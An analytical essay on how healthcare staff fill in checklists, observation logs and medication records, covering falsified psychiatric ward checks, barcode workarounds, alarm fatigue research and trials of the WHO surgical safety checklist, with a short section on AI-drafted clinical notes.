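In an invented example, explaining an empty box takes a staff member five minutes, and one false tick in 10,000 is discovered. The penalty would then have to be as bad as 50,000 minutes of extra work, or about five months at full time, to make them leave the box empty. Most staff probably tick out of habit, not calculation, but the example suggests that even severe punishment may deter few people if discovery is very rare.

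In September 2009, Ontario's health ministry required every hospital operating room to use a three-part checklist, which hospitals could modify. Public reporting of compliance began in July 2010, using figures the hospitals supplied themselves. According to the Maclean's article *Science-ish looks at the evidence on doctors ticking boxes*, nobody audited what Canadian hospitals reported. Reported checklist use soon exceeded 98% in a large group of children's operations, but researchers found no matching fall in complications.

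The 98% may well have been the true share of operations in which a team used the checklist. But a hospital could report a rate that high whether its teams discuss every item or a nurse ticks the list alone. Ministry data also suggest that public reporting increased checklist use in academic children's hospitals. If the hospitals reported those data themselves, some of the increase could reflect more consistent ticking rather than more use of the checklist.

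Hospitals can also make the list longer with outside readers in mind. Marty Makary, a surgeon who helped develop the original checklist, told Maclean's that hospitals' risk managers and legal departments had bloated it. He warned that staff who found a list too burdensome would "document they are using them, and not use them".

### Theories of the empty form

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. These procedures often fit the daily work badly, so an organisation can use the paperwork to satisfy outsiders while staff work as they did before. It then avoids inspecting the work too closely and relies on everyone's good faith. On this view, a hospital could report full compliance for years without much change in its operating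 rooms, and without anyone planning to deceive.

Another explanation, usually credited to the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistic becomes a worse guide once people face rewards or penalties based on it. Ward staff might tick boxes honestly while only they read the list, and less honestly once the hospital publishes a league table. Meyer and Rowan's theory applies even if the record was never a good guide to the work.

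Researchers would need observations from before and after a measure became public to tell these explanations apart, and Ontario's self-reported figures cannot provide them. Some studies outside surgery show which entries are false as well as how many.

### Examinations in emergency doctors' notes

In the United States, a doctor's note also helps to determine payment. In 1995, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, introduced policies that tied payment to documentation. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared such notes with what nine trainee emergency doctors did in 180 consultations at two hospitals. Observers followed the doctors, recorded audio and noted each physical examination on a form. The doctors thought the study was about how they took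 histories and examined patients.

The "review of systems" in the note lists the parts of the body whose symptoms the doctor has asked about. The median note covered 14 systems, and the median recording covered five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems listed. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the physical examinations that they could have seen or heard, such as listening to the lungs with a stethoscope.

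One stock sentence accounts for many of the false entries. In 97 notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. I calculated from their totals that this sentence added 657 systems, of which the recordings confirmed 48 (7%). The recordings confirmed only 54% of the systems that doctors listed individually.

The false examinations followed a pattern. The table gives the share of recorded examinations that observers did not see, by the patient's complaint.

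| Patient's complaint | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Chest pain or breathlessness | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| Abdominal or genitourinary | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

The doctors nearly always examined the part of the body the patient had come about. Most of the unsupported entries concerned other parts, where a missed examination was less likely to matter. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this if the doctors examined patients according to their complaints and wrote notes to satisfy someone else.

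Observers probably missed some examinations, since most observers were students and doctors may have seen patients when none was there. But missed observations do not easily explain the pattern in the table, because observers saw all eight ear, nose and throat examinations recorded for patients with complaints in that area. The sample is a bigger limitation, because all the doctors came from one training programme and three of the original 12 withdrew, citing privacy, after learning the study's real purpose.

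Berdahl and colleagues suspected payment rules and auto-filling templates but could not test either. They had chosen two hospitals partly to see whether local billing pressure made a difference, and each doctor behaved much the same at both. This is evidence against local pressure as the main cause, but we can learn little from it about national payment rules or habits that doctors carried from one hospital to the other.

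### Barcodes on the door frame

Hospitals introduced barcode scanners partly to make medication records more reliable. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer gives a warning if either doesn't match the prescription. The nurse can override the warning by entering a reason. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed the computer logs.

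Researchers studying barcode scanning of hospital medication found 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, supply cupboards or the scanner itself, or wore them on their belts or sleeves. Scanning such a copy creates a record that a nurse identified the patient at the bedside, although the patient may have been in another room. Nurses also recorded drugs as given before patients had swallowed them, because the software prompted them for the entry straight after the scan.

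In one month of logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the barcode system for 10.3% of the medicines they gave and 4.2% of the patient checks. An override is usually an honest entry, because the nurse records that the normal check did not take place and why. Scanning a copied barcode on a door frame looks like perfect compliance and does not count as an override. A manager who reduced overrides by reprimanding nurses might therefore get more copied barcodes and a less accurate record.

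The main causes seem to have been poor equipment and a poor fit with the work. In 3,631 of the 6,035 overridden patient checks, the patient had no readable wristband barcode. Another 1,334 involved flat batteries, broken scanners or similar faults. Some computer carts were too large for patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and could not see a warning that they had the wrong patient. The 31 causes that Koppel and colleagues identified also included understaffing and the belief that scanning added nothing to a nurse's own check. A nurse who scans a copied barcode knows that it is not on the patient, but she may be trying to get a drug to the right person on time with a faulty scanner.

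### Observation logs on psychiatric wards

On psychiatric wards, staff check patients at set intervals and log each check. Veale (2019), in *Against the stream*, gives two to four checks an hour as the usual rate for high-level intermittent observation. After a death, an inquest can sometimes compare the log with the ward's security footage.

Najib Naagi, aged 55, was on a secure ward in London in January 2025. At half past every hour, a member of staff had to look through the panel in his bedroom door and check that he was breathing. A support worker logged checks at 4.30, 5.30 and 6.30 a.m. Hassell (2026) writes in the coroner's report, *Najib Naagi*, that cameras showed the support worker at the panel at 4.48 and 6.18, 90 minutes apart. The support worker repeated the false times in her statement and at the inquest, and admitted the error only when the coroner challenged her directly.

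The hospital trust's solicitor argued that she had also looked in at 6.36, so the ward had made the correct number of checks that night. Hassell rejected the argument, because anyone reading the log to find out when Mr Naagi was last seen well would get the wrong answer. One false entry also cast doubt on the rest of the log, including the entries for other patients. Mr Naagi died of natural causes, and the coroner did not find that a punctual check would have saved him. The trust later apologised and accepted that the records were inaccurate, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS Trust admits inaccurate patient records after coroner's criticism*.

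In another case, a nurse invented checks to fill gaps in the log. Mahamoud Ali was due for observation every 15 minutes on a ward run by East London NHS Foundation Trust. At about 5.40 p.m. a nurse saw that the entries for 5.00, 5.15 and 5.30 were blank and filled in all three, recording that he was asleep. Staff found him unresponsive about 20 minutes later, and he died within the week. In *Mahamoud Ali*, Naqshbandi (2024) reports that the trust knew of 11 later deaths in which staff may have recorded checks they had not done. In October 2023, a year after it began a project to improve observations, the trust had told staff that falsification had increased.

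A jury found that several members of staff at a Nottingham hospital had missed 17 checks in the hours before a man's death, according to the BBC's *Nottingham hospital staff falsified records on patient who died*. Cameras showed staff logging checks on a tablet computer while they were nowhere near him.

These cases show that falsification happens at several trusts, but not how common it is. ELFT (2026) explained that a member of its legal team had found the 11 cases by reviewing inquests, so the count excludes false entries about patients who survived. Trends are also hard to interpret. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Anna Elliott*, a coroner could not tell whether missed observations had actually increased or staff were reporting them more honestly.

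### Workload, fear and deceit

The staff in the Naagi and Ali cases made entries they must have known were untrue. The coroners' reports do not establish why. Overwork can lead staff to make false entries deliberately, so deceit does not rule out workload as the cause.

Nurses often mention workload. In interviews for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, one said that when the ward was busy and a patient seemed fine, staff filled in a missing hourly reading from the readings around it. Another recorded the same position for every patient in several rooms, all on the left side at ten o'clock and all on the right at noon. In the BBC's *Health workers falsified checks of man found dead*, a healthcare assistant in Coventry told an inquest he had been the only member of staff on the floor. He had been taking patients out for cigarettes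 and doing laundry during the hour he was meant to be checking on others.

Overwork does not explain every case. *Midwives' respect and disrespect of women during facility-based childbirth in urban Tanzania* describes a midwife who completed a labour chart after the birth, although she had never checked the baby's heartbeat or the mother's contractions. She also recorded a postnatal check before it was due. The researchers, who observed the labour wards directly, named weak management as one contributor to the wider pattern of poor care.

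Fear of blame is harder to observe, because people who fear punishment have reason not to admit it. HSSIB's *Mental health inpatient settings* (2025), a report by England's health safety investigator, links fear of blame to a more defensive culture. The clearest signs of concealment are changes made to records after a death. The BBC's *Under-fire NHS trust recorded patient ate breakfast three days after he died* mentions two suicides in which inquests concluded that somebody had altered the records afterwards.

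Warnings from coroners could make the problem worse. Once a coroner has criticised a ward for missed checks, a blank entry in the log is riskier for the staff on duty. This might partly explain why falsification rose during ELFT's improvement project, though better detection could also explain it. Knowing about earlier criticism is not enough to prevent false entries. In the Elliott case, staff recorded checks that nobody had done, and every witness at the inquest had been trained and knew of a previous warning about falsified observations.

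ELFT's analysis, in another document from 2026, found that common themes had been hard to identify in earlier reviews of these incidents, perhaps because so many features of the work contribute. The trust has also told its board that it wants staff to be able to record a missed observation truthfully, according to the Hackney Gazette. Hassell asked for the same thing in the Naagi case. Staff would then have less to fear from leaving a box empty, which may do more good than a harsher penalty for false entries. Managers would have to accept worse-looking figures without punishing the ward that reported them.

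The largest current investigation, the Lampard Inquiry into deaths among mental health inpatients in Essex, has not reached conclusions. Its *Opening Statement of Counsel to the Inquiry* (2026) lists falsified observation records among the failings that bereaved families describe. An undercover reporter who worked on the wards in 2022 was due to give evidence about copied-and-pasted notes and observations that may not have taken place. A ward manager said in evidence that staff often treated care plans as an administrative requirement. The inquiry still has to test these allegations and personal accounts. It also believes that some staff have not come forward because they fear repercussions at work, so the evidence may be incomplete.

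### What accurate records are for

Defensive documentation does harm when it replaces care or misstates it, but record-keeping is still useful. A nurse starting a shift needs to know when a colleague last saw the patient well, and an investigator needs the same information after a death. In *Experiences of operational managers regarding record keeping by new professional nurses*, managers in South African hospitals complained that incomplete records undermined communication and could harm patients. One manager wanted nurses to write legibly and include the date and time "just to cover themselves". An entry like that protects the nurse and also helps the next person who treats the patient.

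Honest records can also expose poor checks. Lajos Mandrik took his own life on a London ward in 2023, during a period of more than three hours when nobody was assigned to observe him. In *Lajos Mandrik*, the coroner, Furniss (2026), found entries such as "Corridor – pacing" in the ward's other logs. The trust's policy was that staff should at least try to engage with the patient at every observation. The entries were probably true, and they showed that staff had looked at patients without speaking to them. If staff had copied the policy's wording into every entry, the fault would have been much harder to find.

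Staff may also give good care and leave the checklist blank, like the British emergency nurses who had already written their observations on the usual chart. An auditor who treats every blank as a failure gives such staff a reason to spend time on a second entry instead of on the patient.

### Notes drafted by AI

Software based on language models can now draft a doctor's note from a sound recording of the consultation. Berdahl's study predates this software, but a human scribe helped write the note in about half of its consultations. Observers confirmed 53.6% of documented examinations with a scribe and 52.8% without. For the review of systems, the figures were 36.7% and 40.1%. The comparison is rough because all the consultations with a scribe took place at one of the two hospitals, but it doesn't suggest that scribes made the notes more accurate.

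An AI draft could improve the review of systems, because a recording contains the doctor's questions and the software could list only the symptoms that came up. Physical examinations are more difficult because a doctor may press on a patient's abdomen without saying anything, and the software must then omit the examination or fill it in without evidence. A model trained on existing notes might well add a normal throat examination for a patient with chest pain, since doctors often write one. In Berdahl's sample, 85% of those entries were unsupported.

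Comparing the draft with a transcript would not reliably catch this mistake, because an examination that the doctor did without speaking would be missing from the transcript, as would one that never happened. Researchers would need a camera or an observer in the room to distinguish the two.

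## How repeated false alarms change responses

Researchers know much more about how staff respond to alarms than about how attentively they complete checklists, because bedside monitors log when each alarm sounds and cameras can show when someone comes to look. Alarms are also the best-measured example of a safety signal that may lose its effect through repetition.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, drew wide attention to the problem with *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients had died. It also described a 60-year-old man with a head injury whose monitor signalled a racing heart and falling oxygen. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm showed he had stopped breathing. According to ECRI's *Alarm Management as a Patient Safety Goal*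 (2013), the commission then made alarm management a national safety goal for 2014.

The commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. But reporting was voluntary, so the 98 events cannot be used to estimate how often such harm occurs. The reports also cited inadequate or missing alarm systems 30 times, and alarms that were not audible everywhere 25 times, which staff could have missed without being fatigued.

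### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

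Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances, using all the available heart tracings, blood pressure readings and patient records, and found that 88.8% were false. One patient with weak heart signals produced 45% of these alarms, so the overall rate depends heavily on that patient.

Accuracy varied widely by alarm type. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, were false 32% of the time, while those for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm, were false 97% of the time. Nurses who have learned this from experience have good reason to treat the two alarms differently.

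Many true alarms also needed no action. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the episodes reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

### Why a good monitor is usually wrong

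The positive predictive value of an alarm is the share of alarms that are right. It depends on the monitor's sensitivity (*s*), which is the share of events that trigger an alarm, and on its false-alarm rate (*f*), which is the share of event-free periods in which it fires anyway. It also depends on the base rate (*b*), which is the share of periods that contain an event:

positive predictive value = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

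Suppose a monitor catches 95% of events and wrongly fires in 10% of event-free periods, and 1% of periods contain an event:

(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.0095 ÷ 0.1085 ≈ 9%

In 10,000 periods, the monitor would give 95 true alarms and 990 false ones. Catching every event would barely change the predictive value, since it would add only five true alarms and leave the 990 false ones. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise the predictive value to 16%. If the same monitor were used on sicker patients, with events in 10% of periods, about half of its alarms would be true.

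The 88.8% that Drew and colleagues call a "false positive rate" is the share of alarms that were false, or 100% minus the positive predictive value. It does not mean that the monitors fired in 88.8% of uneventful periods.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time is still useful. In this example, the chance of an event is 9% when the alarm sounds, compared with 1% overall and about 0.06% when the monitor is silent. A nurse who ignored every alarm would be right 91% of the time but would miss all 95 events that the monitor caught.

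### Slower responses after alarms that needed nothing

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and either led to treatment or a consultation or should have done. Among alarms about the patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on an ordinary ward. Part of the difference may be because intensive care patients were sicker, but the ward's monitors also gave less accurate readings.

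The researchers then looked at alarms of potentially critical types that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Earlier non-actionable alarms | Median response, minutes | Time by which nurses had answered 90%, minutes | Modelled response, minutes (95% confidence interval) |
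|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 2.8 (1.9–3.8) |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 5.3 (4.0–6.7) |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.5 (4.3–12.7) |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 7.7 (6.3–9.1) |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 11.5 (9.6–13.3) |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 63.8 | 15.6 (11.0–20.1) |

Nurses responded more slowly after more non-actionable alarms, but the pattern is less regular than in the modelled times. On the ward, the median response time was lowest after 80 or more alarms, and the slowing appeared among the longest response times. The differences between the middle and highest groups could be due to chance.

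These times also do not measure delays in rescuing children, because the researchers classed an alarm as potentially critical by its type, and most such alarms needed no action. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness, so nurses may have been slower because they were busier. Some may also have recently examined the child and found a loose sensor.

The same group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical. Nurses responded to those in about a minute on average, while the median response time for alarms in general was about ten minutes. An average from 50 alarms is imprecise, but it suggests that nurses did not treat all alarms alike.

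Staff in Swedish emergency departments also distinguished between alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms at three hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the confirmation time for high-severity alarms, but fewer than five extra alarms an hour did so for low-severity ones. On those estimates, a rise from 30 to 120 alarms an hour would delay high-severity confirmations by less than a second and low-severity ones by about 19 seconds. These times are not comparable with those from Philadelphia, because confirming an alarm is not the same as examining the patient.

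### Habituation, overload or reasonable doubt

Nurses might respond slowly to an alarm because of sensory habituation, in which people react less to a sound simply because it repeats. They might notice the alarm but be too overloaded to respond quickly. Or they might hear it, have time to go, and reasonably decide that it is probably false. A new sound might reduce habituation, and more staff might reduce overload, but neither would give nurses more reason to believe the alarm.

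Most research is badly suited to separating these explanations. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* found that researchers mainly used questionnaires, and only two of the studies it covered were laboratory experiments. The definition of alarm fatigue it proposes combines sensory overload, emotional strain and desensitisation.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the electronic alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received over three and a half years. About 1.27 million were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 were warnings about drug interactions or allergies.

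The researchers expected that habituation would make acceptance of a new alert decline over time. Six new reminders had enough data to check, and acceptance fell from an early peak for only one of them. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen later in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. This is evidence against strong habituation, but six reminders are too few to rule it out. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

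Clinicians typically accepted about 19% of reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower, in relative terms, for each additional reminder per consultation, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. The median clinician accepted almost no drug warnings, so no factor could have lowered that rate much.

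Ancker and colleagues interpreted these results as overload, in which they include the effort of sorting useful alerts from useless ones. Reasonable doubt about whether a reminder suits the patient would explain the effect of repeats at least as well. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. A clinician who has already decided that a reminder does not suit a patient learns little from seeing it again. Clinicians who received more drug warnings were also more likely to accept reminders. Simple overload would not lead us to expect this, though differences between their patients may explain it.

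The later Philadelphia study supports more than one explanation for nurses' response times. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded faster early in a shift and when they had only one patient, which suggests that tiredness or workload slows responses. They also responded faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and to patients who had already had an alarm that needed intervention. Habituation to a sound would not explain why responses varied with a patient's history.

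*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), an observational study on another children's ward, similarly found that nurses used clinical details and context to decide how to respond. The study cites rates of up to 152 alarms per patient per day outside intensive care, with as few as 1% clinically important. At those extremes, a nurse with four patients would hear about 300 alarms in 12 hours. Spending one minute on each would take five hours and find about three important problems.

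Doubting alarms is reasonable only if staff can tell which ones matter. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it proves worthwhile. If 9% of alarms are true and a nurse answers a random 9% of all alarms, she will answer only 9% of the true ones. In Philadelphia, many alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so it didn't help her decide which alarms to answer.

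People who discount alerts may not feel fatigued. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described the record system's alerts as ineffective and said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A questionnaire about tiredness might miss this clinician, even though a useful alert from that system would probably have no effect on them.

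### What happens when hospitals reduce the load

Some of the San Francisco alarms came from settings that staff could have changed. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's upper alarm limit was 130. Raising the limit to the manufacturer's default of 150 would probably have prevented many of the alarms.

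The hospital had also made the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm audible, though the manufacturer had set it as a silent message. It sounded 4,361 times in the month. Nearly 95% of these alarms were false, guidelines recommend no treatment for the true ones, and none accompanied a cardiac arrest. Giving alarms different levels of urgency helps only if a hospital reserves the louder levels for events that need a response.

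The nurse who hears the alarms may not have the authority to change the alarm limits. In Philadelphia, nurses needed a doctor's order. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, write that most Israeli hospitals have reserved the decision for doctors, partly because of concerns about risk management.

Delaying alarms briefly could also prevent many of them. One change in the heart tracing must last at least a minute to count as a sign of poor blood supply, but in one San Francisco unit, 91% of alarms for this change stopped within a minute. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. However, a delay also makes every true alarm arrive later. Thirty seconds is short compared with a ten-minute wait for a nurse, but it would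 be dangerous if a patient's heart had stopped.

These figures estimate how many alarms a delay might remove, but they don't measure whether staff would respond better to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could fall this much without any change in pharmacists' behaviour. If they override 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they always overrode, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. A better test would compare responses to the same useful alerts before and after the change.

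Guidance may modestly improve how staff respond to alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs, and dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something other than the manual may have caused the improvement.

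Recent reviews do not establish that reducing alarms makes patients safer. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found reports of fewer false alarms and shorter response times, mainly from an earlier review of seven varied studies, but judged the effects on safety uncertain. For alerts in electronic records, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that single-site studies had shown tiered alerts to be feasible, which does not establish that they benefit patients.

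New devices can add more alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies that examined alerting, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Staff sometimes disabled alarms because they had already found the volume unsustainable. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* is the protocol for a planned trial in London that would randomly assign 200 surgical patients to continuous monitoring with or without alerts. The trial could help show whether the alerts are worth having.

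### Alarms and checklist items

Alarms interrupt a nurse's work and are usually false, so leaving one for a few minutes is nearly always harmless. Checklist questions come at expected moments, but the answer is usually "yes", so agreeing with the surgeon at a time-out is nearly always harmless too.

The findings on repeated alerts are probably the most relevant to checklists. Asking a patient about allergies after two colleagues have already asked is like showing a doctor a reminder they have already considered, except that asking again may reveal a colleague's mistake.

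The effect of the number of alarms is harder to apply to checklists. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating studies of monitor alarms as direct evidence about alerts in electronic records, and checklists differ from monitor alarms even more than those alerts do. Nurses may hear hundreds of alarms in a shift, whereas a surgical team holds three planned pauses per operation. The Swiss hospital test is better evidence about checklists than any count of alarms because it directly tested adding a briefing, which did not make time-outs worse.

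An alarm also provides some evidence, however weak, that something is wrong. Teams ask a checklist question whether or not there is a problem, so it has no positive predictive value in the same sense. Its value depends on how often the true answer is "no" and how often the team notices when it is. Engineers can make an alarm more accurate with better sensors or signal filtering, but these methods don't apply to a question such as "is this the right side?" The closest equivalent to adjusting an alarm's limits is to ask some questions only when they are relevant, as two of the Swiss hospitals did.

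Inattention is also easier to detect with alarms than with checklists, because hospitals can measure how long a nurse takes to respond to an alarm, whereas a false tick looks the same as a true one.

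## Whether incomplete checklists harm patients

When a team skips part of the checklist, the patient may lose a benefit of the full list. Ticking an item nobody checked may also falsely reassure the team, which could leave the patient worse off than having no checklist. Large studies conflict on whether patients lose the benefit. The evidence for false reassurance is mostly single cases, such as that of the woman whose form recorded a site mark that nobody had made.

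Leaving half of the checklist undone cannot harm patients much unless the checklist reduces deaths and complications.

### Eight hospitals before and after

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported the results of WHO's pilot study, which compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before their hospital introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The eight hospitals ranged from large ones in London and Seattle to a district hospital in Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications, including deaths, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

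Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, but their study lasted less than a year, so gradual improvement in surgery is unlikely to explain such a large drop in complications. Staff may also have taken more care because they were being studied, which is harder to rule out. The drop was significant with or without adjustment for whether a data collector was in the room, but staff knew about the study even when no data collector was there.

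The teams also used the checklist imperfectly. The researchers tracked six safety measures, including timely antibiotics, pulse oximetry and spoken confirmation of the patient's identity and the surgical site. Patients received all six in 34.2% of operations before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards. If the checklist caused the improvement, it did so even though teams still omitted at least one measure for more than 40% of patients.

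It is also unclear how the checklist worked. At one hospital in a high-income country, teams did all six safety measures for 94.1% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 94.2% afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The study required team briefings but could not measure how often they happened, so they may have contributed. Staff may also have taken more care because they were being studied.

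The cause is easier to guess at one of the poorer hospitals, where the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 29.8% to 96.2% and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. This hospital scored zero for "all six measures" in both periods, partly because staff almost never recorded a proper airway assessment. A whole-list score would therefore have missed the improvement in antibiotic use, which probably helped its patients most.

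### A randomised rollout in Norway

Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design, a stepped-wedge trial, at two Norwegian hospitals. Every unit in such a trial eventually adopts the checklist, in random order. Researchers can compare units that have started with units still waiting, and a general improvement in care should show up in both.

According to Patient Safety Solutions, complications at two hospitals using a checklist fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and the average stay shortened by 0.8 days. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance. At the smaller hospital, a community hospital, deaths fell from 1.9% to 0.2%, a statistically significant difference. But a ninefold fall is implausibly large for a checklist, so this result deserves less weight than the result for both hospitals.

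Although the order of introduction was drawn by lot, staff knew when they were using the checklist and may have changed other habits too. The hospitals also adapted the checklist to local needs, tested it first, trained all the professions involved and developed local champions. The trial is good evidence for a checklist introduced with that much support, but weaker evidence for one introduced without it.

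A programme in South Carolina offered hospitals similar support. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (2017) reports that 14 hospitals completed it, and the share of their patients who died within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. In hospitals that did not take part, the share rose from 3.50% to 3.71%, so a statewide trend probably doesn't explain the fall. But hospitals chose whether to join and whether to finish, and the 14 that finished may have been better managed and improving anyway.

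### Ontario's mandate

The main evidence on the other side comes from Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report their use of the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used administrative records of about 216,000 procedures at 101 hospitals. For each hospital, it compared three months of surgery before the checklist with three months after, leaving out the three months on either side of its introduction.

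After adjustment for differences between patients and operations, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was significant. Individual complications showed no consistent trend, as unplanned returns to the operating room became less common and recorded deep vein clots became more common.

In *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016) did a similar study of 28,772 children's operations at 116 hospitals, comparing a full year before the reporting rule with a full year after it. The complication rate was 4.08% before and 4.12% after. Only one child in the study died, which is too few to measure any effect on deaths.

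| Study | Design | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, eight hospitals | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Haugen and colleagues | Randomised order of introduction, two hospitals | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% → 11.5% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% → 3.82% (not significant) |
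| O'Leary and colleagues | Before and after, children at 116 hospitals | One death in total | 4.08% → 4.12% (not significant) |

A result that is not statistically significant can still be compatible with a useful benefit. These studies report odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. For a rare outcome such as death after surgery, an odds ratio of 0.8 means roughly a 20% lower risk. Urbach and colleagues estimated an odds ratio for death of 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. This interval excludes the near-halving seen in the pilot study but is compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth.

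The observed difference, if real, would mean six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations. A simple comparison would need about 294,000 operations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the Ontario study had about 108,000. The interval for complications was narrower, from 0.90 to 1.03, so the mandate is unlikely to have lowered the odds of a recorded complication by more than about 10%.

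The Ontario results differ from Norway's partly because the studies had different patients and counted complications differently. About 61% of the Ontario procedures were day cases, and a fifth were eye operations. Urbach and colleagues identified complications from administrative codes, which miss more of them than following patients or reading their notes. Missing codes could have hidden a real fall in complications, but this is much less of a problem for deaths.

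### Was Ontario's compliance hollow?

In an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health argued that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because it was "not actually used". His explanation is plausible because the hospitals' near-perfect compliance figures were self-reported, but the evidence for it is indirect, since neither Ontario study observed any operations.

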